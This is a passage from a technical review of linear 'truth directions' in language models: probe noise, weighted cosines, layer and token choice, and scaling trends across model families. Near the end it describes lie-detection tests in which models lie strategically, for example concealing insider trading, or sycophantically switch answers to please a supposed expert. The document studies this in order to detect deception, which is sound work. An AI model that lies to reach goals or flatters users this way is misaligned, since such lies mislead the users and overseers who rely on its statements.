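Here *r*_A is the reliability of direction A, meaning the cosine between two estimates of it from separate samples of the same size. Vicidomini uses the example of reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. With those values, two identical directions would have a measured cosine of only about 0.85, and a true cosine of 0.6 would be measured as 0.51.

One can estimate a direction's reliability by splitting the dataset in half and taking the cosine *r*_half between the directions from the two halves. The direction from the full dataset uses twice as much data, so its reliability is higher, at 2*r*_half / (1 + *r*_half).

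Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shows how this depends on width. For a difference of means from *n* true and *n* false statements,

*r*_half ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*.

The distance between the two averages is ρ, in units of the standard deviation along a single dimension. Suppose two models both have ρ = 4 and round scatter, and each direction comes from 500 true and 500 false statements:

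| | 896 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions from two halves of a dataset | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Reliability of the full estimate | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Observed cosine between two datasets if the true cosine is 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| AUROC on new statements from the same dataset | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These hypothetical models differ only in width and have the same true cosine, but the measured cosine is less than half as large in the wider one. The wider model's probe still has an AUROC of 0.95, so a probe can classify accurately without estimating the direction precisely.

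Wider models don't necessarily have noisier directions, because ρ may grow with width. If ρ grows in proportion to √*d*, width has no effect on the noise. Varshney compared 256 harmful requests with 256 harmless ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found ρ between 33 and 61, so the directions from the two halves had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99.

Truth directions can be much weaker for some kinds of statements than for others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 25, Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction accounts for 17 per cent of the variance among plain facts but only 1 per cent for one-step arithmetic. Noise may therefore partly explain why their arithmetic directions converged less across layers.

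Noise can also make directions appear to converge. If true and false statements separate more clearly in larger models or later layers, the directions are estimated more reliably, and the observed cosine rises even if the true cosine stays the same. But independent errors can't turn a negative cosine positive on average, so something else must explain why the directions for affirmative and negated statements change from opposite to aligned.

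If both halves of a split contain statements about the same topic, the directions computed from them share that topic's features and look more reliable than they are. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), which studies directions for positive and negative sentiment, keeps all four sentence pairs on a topic in the same half and averages over 100 random splits.

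*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a different check. It resamples the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refits the probe each time, and counts the direction as stable if the new directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This standard is lenient because the resampled directions share the original's sampling error. For a difference-of-means direction, pure noise would score about 0.71, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.44.

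Dividing an observed cosine by √(*r*_A *r*_B) estimates the true cosine, but it also magnifies any remaining error when either reliability is low. Vicidomini treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed. Those assumptions are doubtful for the cities and negated cities datasets anyway, because both cover the same facts and their errors may not be independent.

### Weighting the cosine by the data

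The covariance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues use is known as the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probe directions *w*_A and *w*_B, it is

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. Dimensions along which the activations barely vary hardly affect the scores, so they hardly count.

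For example, in a model whose activations have two numbers, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first activation number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second 0.1, both probes' scores depend mostly on the first number and are nearly identical. The weighted cosine is 0.998.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99. A near-zero plain cosine in a wide model is therefore poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

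The fit is so close because both measures depend on the same quantity, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false test statements, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within each group. If the groups are equally large and their scores are bell-shaped, then

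AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ *s* / √(4 + *s*²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula also requires the test dataset's own probe to separate its statements very well. At *s* = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine 0.45, and at *s* = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. The straight-line fit also held in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with an R² of at least 0.93. It dropped to 0.79 for difference-of-means directions, so the measure suits logistic regression better.

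The weighted cosine describes transfer more than it explains it. Computing it requires the test data's covariance and a second probe trained on labelled test data, and anyone with those labels could measure the transfer directly.

A high weighted cosine doesn't show that two datasets share a truth feature either. In the earlier two-number example with perpendicular directions, the diagonal (1, 1) adds two unrelated patterns. Its weighted cosine with the second dataset's direction is still 0.97, because both directions separate that dataset's true and false statements well.

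### Choosing the layer

When each model is compared at only one layer, an effect of depth can be mistaken for an effect of size, as may have happened with LLaMA-2. Bürger and colleagues pick the layer with the highest ratio of separation to scatter, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks within a single model.

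Suppose a small and a large model both follow the pattern of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the implied cosine between affirmative and negated directions is zero at 38 per cent of the depth and positive at 50 per cent. If the ratio peaked at 38 per cent in the small model and 50 per cent in the large one, comparing the models at their peaks would make agreement seem to improve with size, even though the cosine was the same in both at every relative depth. Vicidomini found that the relative depth with the best separation also varies between models, so fixing one relative depth for all of them doesn't solve the problem.

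Picking the best of many layers causes a different bias, since one layer will usually score well by luck. Vicidomini measured this with a permutation test on 45 pairs of statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test randomly swaps the true and false labels within pairs, repeats the analysis, including the search for the best layer, and records the best AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, the average was 0.588 instead of 0.5, and 5 per cent of the results exceeded 0.664. Luck could therefore explain a score of 0.6, but not the 0.938 obtained with the real labels.

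The bias grows with the number of layers. If the layers were independent and all performed at chance, the best layer's score on 45 pairs would average about 0.61 in a 16-layer model and 0.65 in an 80-layer one. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

Transfer scores have the same problem. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B because probes transferred best between their truth datasets at about that depth. This is a sensible way to find a good detector, but it leaves the transfer scores on those datasets somewhat inflated.

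### Choosing the token

Vicidomini's pairs differ in one word, as in "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences end with the same token, the full stop, so any difference between its activations in the two sentences must come from earlier words. Without the full stop, the last activation would belong to "star" or "planet", which would make it hard to separate the identity of the word from the truth of the statement.

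Dropping the full stop changed how many dimensions truth seemed to need. Vicidomini compared the AUROC of a full linear probe with that of a single axis, the strongest direction in the differences between paired statements. Without the full stop, the average gap across six models shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes the smaller gap to the final word rather than to truth needing only one dimension. Without the full stop, the average AUROC was 0.534 even before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined any words.

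The direction also changed. The axes with and without the full stop had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of more than 60 degrees. Researchers who read the last word in one model and the full stop in another could mistake a change this large for a difference between the models.

Probing the same token in every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. LLaMA-2-70B gathers information about the whole sentence at the full stop for only some of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so a probe there may miss information held elsewhere. Ying and colleagues average the activations over all tokens of the model's reply. This average depends less on any one position, but it includes early tokens that can't reflect the whole claim.

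### Asking the model to judge

Most of these experiments give the model only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the activation at the final colon. For plain facts, negated facts and conjunctions, the truth directions found this way were almost perpendicular to those found without the prompt. Prompts that asked for a judgement in different words gave directions close to one another.

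Several control prompts narrow down the cause:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation mark is not responsible.
- Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer" gave nearly the same direction as the bare statement, so the question alone is not enough.
- Replacing the question with nonsense words or a neutral request to read the sentence, but keeping "Answer:", also turned the direction, though less than asking for a judgement did. Transfer between tasks stayed much as it was without a prompt.

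Asking the models for a judgement did improve transfer in some cases. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC of probes trained on one-step arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.0 on plain facts, negated facts and conjunctions. In the Gemma models, the gain was clearer for probes trained on the counting tasks.

One possible reason is that the activation after "Answer:" contains the word the model is about to output. If that word is "yes" for every true statement, probes will transfer between tasks even if the model represented truth differently for each task while processing the text. A larger model that follows the instruction more reliably could then seem to have a more unified representation of truth. Comparing models with a prompt therefore measures something closer to agreement between their answers, a problem that comparing them on bare statements avoids.

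### A protocol for comparing models

A fair test of whether directions agree more in one model than another could go as follows:

1. **Use the same material.** Give every model the same statements, prompt and final punctuation, and keep only facts that all of them know. Otherwise the weaker model's directions will contain more noise.
2. **Fit the directions in the same way.** Use equal numbers of statements, the same kind of probe and the same regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. In two pairs of Qwen models, Ying and colleagues saw a difference between base and chat versions only with a stronger penalty. The two datasets being compared should not share facts.
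3. **Check the token.** Use patching in each model to find where information about the whole statement gathers, then repeat the analysis at a second position.
4. **Measure every layer.** Plot the results against relative depth and compare the whole curves. If the comparison needs a single layer, choose it with facts that play no part in the final test.
5. **Estimate the noise.** At each layer, split the data into halves with different topics and calculate the reliability of each direction. Report raw and corrected cosines together, and draw no conclusion from the cosine where reliability is close to zero.
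6. **Measure transfer both ways.** Report the AUROC from each dataset to the other, alongside a classifier that sees only the words and a probe trained on the test dataset itself. *How High Is 0.6?* expresses a probe's score as a share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling of this kind. It keeps the raw score if the floor is well below chance, as it is for number comparisons.
7. **Test the difference between models.** Shuffle the labels and repeat everything, including the choice of layer, to find what chance alone would produce. Then resample whole topics, using the same ones for every model, to see how much the difference varies with the choice of statements.

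## Is size the cause, and do the trends hold across model families?

Larger models have usually also been trained more and have learned more facts, so a trend with size could come from any of the three. In comparisons between models of the same size, differences in training and knowledge changed how well a single direction separates true from false statements about as much as a sixfold increase in size did. General truth directions appear in several model families, but few studies outside the Llama family test whether directions agree more as models grow.

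### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Language models learn by predicting text, without labels for which sentences are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose why this training could still produce a truth direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, the next claim is more likely to be false too.

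Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2 per cent of the events as certainly not the case. Two events from the same article both had this mark about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would have an event with this mark and no falsehood. The count therefore measures how denials cluster, and falsehoods may cluster differently.

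Ravfogel's group built an artificial language in which the assumption holds exactly, to study its consequences. Each example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, each a single token, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and must now predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain of the correct attribute after a true pair and spread its bets evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

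H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

Tracking truth lowers the loss by a full bit if half the examples are true, but by only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are true and 0.01 bits if 99.9 per cent are. A model trained on mostly true text therefore gains less from tracking truth. In the experiments, the truth direction formed later when the share of true examples (ρ) was higher, but it still formed at 99.9 per cent.

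### How one layer can separate true from false

The simplest model in the study has a single attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. After training, the token for "capital of France" adds a signal for "Paris", the attribute that the model has memorised, and the attribute token subtracts a signal for itself. The two signals cancel if the attribute is "Paris", but if it is "Rome", a positive signal for "Paris" and a negative signal for "Rome" remain, so the activation vector is longer.

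These leftovers point in a different direction for every false pair, so no single direction captures them. The next step, layer normalization, solves this by rescaling every activation to the same length. Suppose each activation has a fixed part of length 1 and a leftover perpendicular to it, with length 0 for true pairs and 1 for false ones. After rescaling to length 1, the fixed part has length 1 for true pairs and 1/√2, or about 0.71, for false ones. A linear probe can then separate true pairs from false ones using the fixed part alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model, no linear probe could separate them at the attribute token without the normalization.

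After a true pair, the rescaling also leaves a stronger signal for the second subject's correct attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more confidently.

The cancellation works only if the model already knows the correct attribute, and in training the model did learn the facts before the linear separation appeared. In a version with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, where 99 per cent of examples were true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches.

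Ravfogel's group found the same order in small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on English sentences from CounterFact. But they trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, and left transfer between relations to future work. The mechanism therefore explains how true and false statements separate, but not why directions from different datasets converge. Its starting assumption offers a possible reason. If falsehoods about cities occur near falsehoods about people, a truth signal shared between the two subjects would improve prediction more than separate ones.

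### Knowledge and truth in a pretrained model

Larger pretrained models have many more components and are trained on far more varied text, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions on them. In LLaMA3-8B, the correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference of means at layer 11 raised the probability of the correct ending again. The model's predictions evidently depend on whether the preceding text is true, as the hypothesis requires.

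They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training. Each input contained several factual statements, and a linear probe predicted whether the statements before the last one were true or false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
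| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a pattern here similar to the two phases, with a jump in memorisation followed by a slower second phase. But their probe figures fit better with memorisation and probe performance rising together. By step 5,000, the share of facts completed correctly had reached 50 per cent of its final value, and the probe had made 45 per cent of its eventual gain over chance. At step 20,000, the figures were 75 and 77 per cent.

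Memorisation and the separation of true from false could rise together even if the model memorises each fact first. Pythia is trained on new facts throughout, so it could be memorising some while already separating true from false for others. Following individual facts through training would test this. The Pythia results are stronger evidence against the normalization mechanism, since Ravfogel's group found no sign of it there and the separation builds up gradually over many layers.

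Pythia had 6.9 billion parameters at every training step, so the probe's rise from chance to an AUROC of 0.83 came from training the model, not from a change in its size.

### Fourteen small models

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, made the broadest comparison of small models in a 2026 preprint covering 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For each model, Vicidomini reports the AUROC of the strongest single direction in the differences between paired true and false CounterFact statements. These statements cover many kinds of fact, so a high score requires a direction that works for most of them. Vicidomini also measured each model's know-rate, the share of 200 facts it completed correctly when prompted.

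| Model | Know-rate | AUROC, strongest direction | AUROC, logistic probe | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 36% |
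| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31% | 0.748 | 0.831 | 59% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 | 56% |
| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 | 53% |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 46% |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 63% |

Within model families, the strongest direction separates true from false statements better in larger models. Its score rises from 0.705 to 0.792 and 0.831 in the three ordinary Qwen models, and from 0.690 to 0.785 in Llama 3.2. The increase in Granite is only 0.02, which is about the sampling error of a single score.

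Scores vary widely among models of similar size, so factors other than size also matter. The four models with about 1 billion parameters range from 0.616 (OLMo 2) to 0.748 (TinyLlama), a slightly wider gap than between the smallest and largest Qwen models. TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B share an architecture, and their logistic probes both score 0.831, but their strongest directions differ by 0.058. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scores slightly below the smallest Qwen model.

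Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a version specialised for programming, fits the idea that knowledge matters more than size. Its know-rate of 32 per cent matches the 1.5B model's, and its AUROC of 0.790 is almost identical. However, it trails the ordinary 3B model by only 0.041 in AUROC and 13 of the 200 facts, and each AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.022, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The contrast is larger in Gemma 2, where chat training raised the AUROC of the strongest direction from 0.777 to 0.876. Knowledge can't explain this gain, because the know-rate fell slightly. The logistic probe barely improved, so the information was evidently there before chat training, but the strongest difference between paired statements separated true from false statements less well. In Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was only 0.013, which is within the sampling error. The effect of chat training therefore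 differs between families, and comparing a small base model with a large chat model could produce a false size trend.

### Does the truth signal become simpler with knowledge?

Vicidomini interprets the gap between the two AUROC columns as truth information outside the strongest direction, and states that this gap shrinks within each family as the know-rate rises. The table only partly supports that trend. In Granite, the gap grows from 0.144 to 0.150 as the know-rate rises from 26 to 34 per cent. The gap also grows slightly between the two smallest Qwen models, and in Gemma it almost disappears while the know-rate falls.

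The gap is also an uncertain measure of how many dimensions are needed to represent truth. A logistic probe uses a single direction too, so a large gap may only mean that the strongest difference between paired statements is a poor choice of truth direction.

Comparing different facts within one model gives better evidence for the role of knowledge, because the architecture and training stay the same. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strongest direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, which Vicidomini chose because the model could reproduce them. On CounterFact, where the know-rate was 32 per cent, the AUROC was 0.792. The difference of 0.146 is larger than the gain from the 0.5B to the 3B model. Common facts may also be easier in other ways, so knowledge may not explain all of the difference.

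Variety among the statements had an even stronger effect than missing knowledge. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the strongest direction scored 0.638, while the logistic probe still scored 0.841. A low score for the strongest direction can therefore come from mixing different kinds of statement, even when a probe can still tell true statements from false ones.

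Know-rates are also rough estimates. Vicidomini counts a fact as known only if the correct answer appears within eight tokens, so a model that phrases its answers differently can score too low. Differences in tokenisation and completion style make the rates hard to compare across families, so OLMo's low AUROC at an average know-rate isn't strong evidence against the role of knowledge.

The depth of the peak is not consistently related to model size. The peak comes earlier in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, at 36 per cent of the depth compared with 50, but later in the larger Granite model than in the smaller one, at 63 per cent compared with 46. The two larger models have the earliest and latest peaks in the set, although both have about 3 billion parameters.

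### Agreement among 33 kinds of fact

Vicidomini measured how closely the directions for different kinds of fact agree, because a direction that works well on a mixture of facts doesn't show this. He fitted one direction to each of 33 categories, including native language, manufacturer and continent, with 60 pairs of statements per category. The cosines between the directions form a 33-by-33 matrix.

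The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how strongly the directions follow common patterns. Call the largest λ₁ and the second largest λ₂. The relative eigengap is

γ = (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁.

If all 33 directions are identical, λ₁ is 33 and λ₂ is 0, so γ is 1. If they are all perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1 and γ is 0. γ is also close to 0 if the categories form two unrelated groups of similar size, because λ₁ and λ₂ are then about equal.

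Vicidomini introduced the eigengap to check whether the matrix fixes the relative signs of the directions, but it also gives a rough measure of agreement. If every pair of directions had the same positive cosine *c*, it would be

γ = 33*c* / (1 + 32*c*).

A cosine of 0.05 between the categories' directions gives an eigengap of 0.63, a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.79, and a cosine of 0.25 gives 0.92. The 14 models have eigengaps from 0.634 to 0.918, so directions 75 to 87 degrees apart could produce these scores. Even a high eigengap therefore shows only that the categories' directions partly align, and they could still be far apart.

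The same matrix also gives the share of conflicting triples, which are sets of three directions whose pairwise cosines have a negative product. This happens, for example, when the cosine is positive for A and B and for B and C, but negative for A and C. Reversing a direction can't remove the conflict. If the signs of the cosines were random, half of all triples would conflict.

| Model | Eigengap | Conflicting triples |
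|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.634 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.817 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.777 | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.740 | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.779 | 14% |
| Granite-1B | 0.659 | 30% |
| Granite-3B | 0.649 | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.854 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 0.918 | 2% |

Agreement doesn't rise steadily with model size. In Qwen, both measures improve sharply from 0.5B to 1.5B and then worsen. The fall in the eigengap is about twice the typical variation between samples of statements. Llama's eigengap rises a little while its share of conflicts stays the same, and Granite's eigengap hardly changes. Gemma-2-2B has a higher eigengap than any of the larger models in the set, and chat training raises it further.

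These results weaken the case that size directly causes convergence, but they cover only small models and affirmative statements. Each direction comes from only 60 pairs, so sampling noise may also have lowered the cosines. Part of the large rise from the 0.5B to the 1.5B Qwen model could come from clearer separation within categories.

Vicidomini also compared the cosine matrices between models to see whether categories with similar directions in one model have similar directions in another. The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models. It averaged 0.80 after correcting for noise and leaving out categories that either model separated poorly. In early layers the correlation was close to zero, so this pattern of similarities develops during processing and doesn't come from the words themselves.

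The arrangement is thus fairly similar across families, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models from different families and 0.86 between models from the same family. Larger models' arrangements aren't steadily more similar to those of other models. Among the Qwen models, the average correlation with the other models was 0.80 at 0.5B, 0.76 at 1.5B and 0.86 at 3B. Different models can evidently organise kinds of fact in a similar way even if those facts don't share a single truth direction.

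### Results from other families

Bürger and colleagues found both the general and the polarity-sensitive direction in all five of the additional models they analysed. For each model, they chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart:

| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, chat | 14 | 35% |
| LLaMA3-8B, base | 12 | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 13 | 41% |
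| Gemma-2-27B, chat | about 20 | 43% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 16 | 57% |

The best layer is again in the early middle or middle of the model, with no clear link to size. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are similar in size, but their best layers are far apart. The two models also differ in how useful t_G is. Bürger and colleagues report that in Gemma-7B, a classifier using both t_G and t_P could be much more accurate than one using t_G alone. They didn't compare the relative strength of the two directions across models, so their results replicate the two-direction structure but not the trend with size.

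Poulis and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama and Gemma. In all four models, truth directions transferred well among simple facts but poorly to the harder counting tasks. Increasing size from 2 to 9 billion parameters therefore did not create the agreement on simple facts or extend it to the counting tasks.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) report a more negative result in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each contains true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they label "neither".

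Common truth probes, including the difference of means and Bürger and colleagues' TTPD, transferred poorly between these datasets. But the task was harder than separating true from false, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also let these probes choose "neither" when a statement wasn't clearly true or false. Many errors came from probes confidently labeling statements about invented places and medicines as true or false. A probe could rank true statements above false ones in every dataset and still make these errors. The low scores therefore show that such probes are limited as lie detectors, more than that truth directions disagree.

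Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also fitted one direction to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. The two directions weren't opposites, and they conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood on a single axis. The third group, invented statements, could produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements cluster around (1, 0), false ones around (−1, 0) and invented ones around (0, 3). True and false lie on a single line, but the difference-of-means directions, (1.5, −1.5) for true against the rest and (−1.5, −1.5) for false against the rest, are perpendicular.

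Their interventions give more support to a general truth direction. They shifted activations along each probe's direction just before the end of a statement and measured how much more this affected the correct ending than a random ending. On their standardised scale, the TTPD direction had an effect of 0.41 across all combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.16 for the difference of means. These results add causal evidence to Bürger and colleagues' classification results. But the main results average over all 16 models, so they don't show whether the effect grows with model size.

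### More directions in larger models

*From Directions to Cones* found more separate ways of changing a model's answers in larger models, whereas one might expect fewer if truth became a single direction as models grow. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Each model answered "Yes" or "No" to simple affirmative statements.

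An optimiser searched for up to five perpendicular directions. Adding any of them should turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and neither should disturb unrelated answers. Any mixture of the directions with positive weights should work as well. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched:

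| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

A single direction switched nearly every answer in models of all sizes, so the smaller models did about as well as the larger ones on this test. Only the larger models reliably supported five directions. Wider activations may simply give the optimiser more room to find perpendicular directions.

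The result counts against the idea that larger models reduce truth to a single direction. It is still compatible with better agreement between datasets, because a model can have one direction that works for many kinds of statement and others that also change its answers. But some of these directions may represent the answer "Yes" instead of truth, because all the statements were affirmative and so truth and "Yes" always coincided.

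Interventions worked best at 60 to 75 per cent of the depth in both families. Most of the peaks that Vicidomini and Bürger et al. found in the separation between true and false statements were earlier. This may be because a model must represent whether a statement is true before it can use that to produce an answer. A study that locates the truth direction by its effect on answers may therefore place it later than one that uses a probe.

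### Size or knowledge?

Size may matter because larger models can store more facts, and a model must have stored a fact before it can distinguish a true version from a false one. An effect of knowledge would then explain the size trend rather than refute it. In Pythia, truth became more readable without an increase in model size. The 1-billion-parameter models differ in how well they separate true from false statements, so equal size doesn't guarantee equal separation.

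However, a model can have factual knowledge without a shared truth direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly along one direction, but that direction scored their negated versions backwards. The model would also have to process its knowledge further, such as by applying the "not", before the directions for affirmative and negated statements could agree.

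The main change in the Llama 2 results was in how different number comparisons related to each other, which greater factual knowledge is unlikely to explain. Better sentence processing is a more plausible explanation, and it would also fit Bao and colleagues' link between agreement and general capability.

The Pythia series would allow a cleaner test, because its developers trained models of many sizes on the same text. Researchers could compare small and large models at training checkpoints where they answer the same factual questions correctly, using balanced affirmative and negated statements at every layer. If the truth directions agreed equally well in small and large models, size would matter mainly through its effect on factual knowledge, but if they still agreed better in the large models, something else about size would have to explain the difference.

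### Where researchers have tested the trends

Most replications concern the existence of truth directions or the layer where they work best. Far fewer compare agreement between directions at different sizes:

| Study | Families and sizes | Agreement compared across sizes? | Layers compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Yes, at three sizes | Yes, in plots of the 13B model |
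| Bao and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3.1, 7B to 70B | Yes, ordered by capability | No, one layer per model |
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Gemma and Gemma 2, 7B to 27B | No | Only to find the best separation |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | Transfer at two sizes per family | Yes, at every layer |
| Vicidomini | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Granite and others, 0.5B to 3B | Yes, among 33 categories | Mainly for separation |
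| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | No, results averaged over models | Only to find the best layer |
| *From Directions to Cones* | Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, 2B to 14B | No, number of directions instead | Yes, for effects on answers |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B | No, training stages instead | Only for separation |

The evidence that agreement improves up to 70 billion parameters comes entirely from Llama models. The comparisons in Qwen, Gemma and Granite stop at much smaller sizes, and the ones among 33 kinds of fact show no steady rise in agreement. Evidence from both Llama and Gemma supports the change from opposite to shared directions across layers.

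None of these studies covers models with more than 70 billion parameters or reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Poulis and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their findings hold for either. The usual method of probing activations at a statement's full stop could read them too early in reasoning models, because these models may determine whether the statement is true only in the text they write after it.

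## Do larger models unify truth beyond simple facts?

The evidence that truth directions agree more in larger models comes mostly from short statements about cities, translations and numbers. Poulis and colleagues found that this agreement did not extend to counting tasks in models of up to 9 billion parameters. There is little sign of steady improvement with size for other kinds of truth or for lies. In the broadest comparison, chat training changed the result at least four times as much as an almost ninefold increase in parameters.

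### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O. | Water has the formula CO₂. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
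| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong action | "This is not wrong", about the same action |

In the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The probes also worked on most existing tests in which a model lies to reach a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

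Some of this transfer may come from wording. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds of statement and made the false ones by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". A probe that detected negation would therefore have some success on all four. Transfer to and from the ethical statements is better evidence that probes detect truth, because ethical statements containing "not" can be true, as "This is not wrong" is when it describes an innocent action.

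The first kind of lying is sycophantic, meaning the model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice science or mathematics question, then asked it again after an introduction from a supposed expert who proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest comparison, the expert proposed the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

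In the second kind, called expectation-inverted, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as the lie, because the user expects a false one. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this data.

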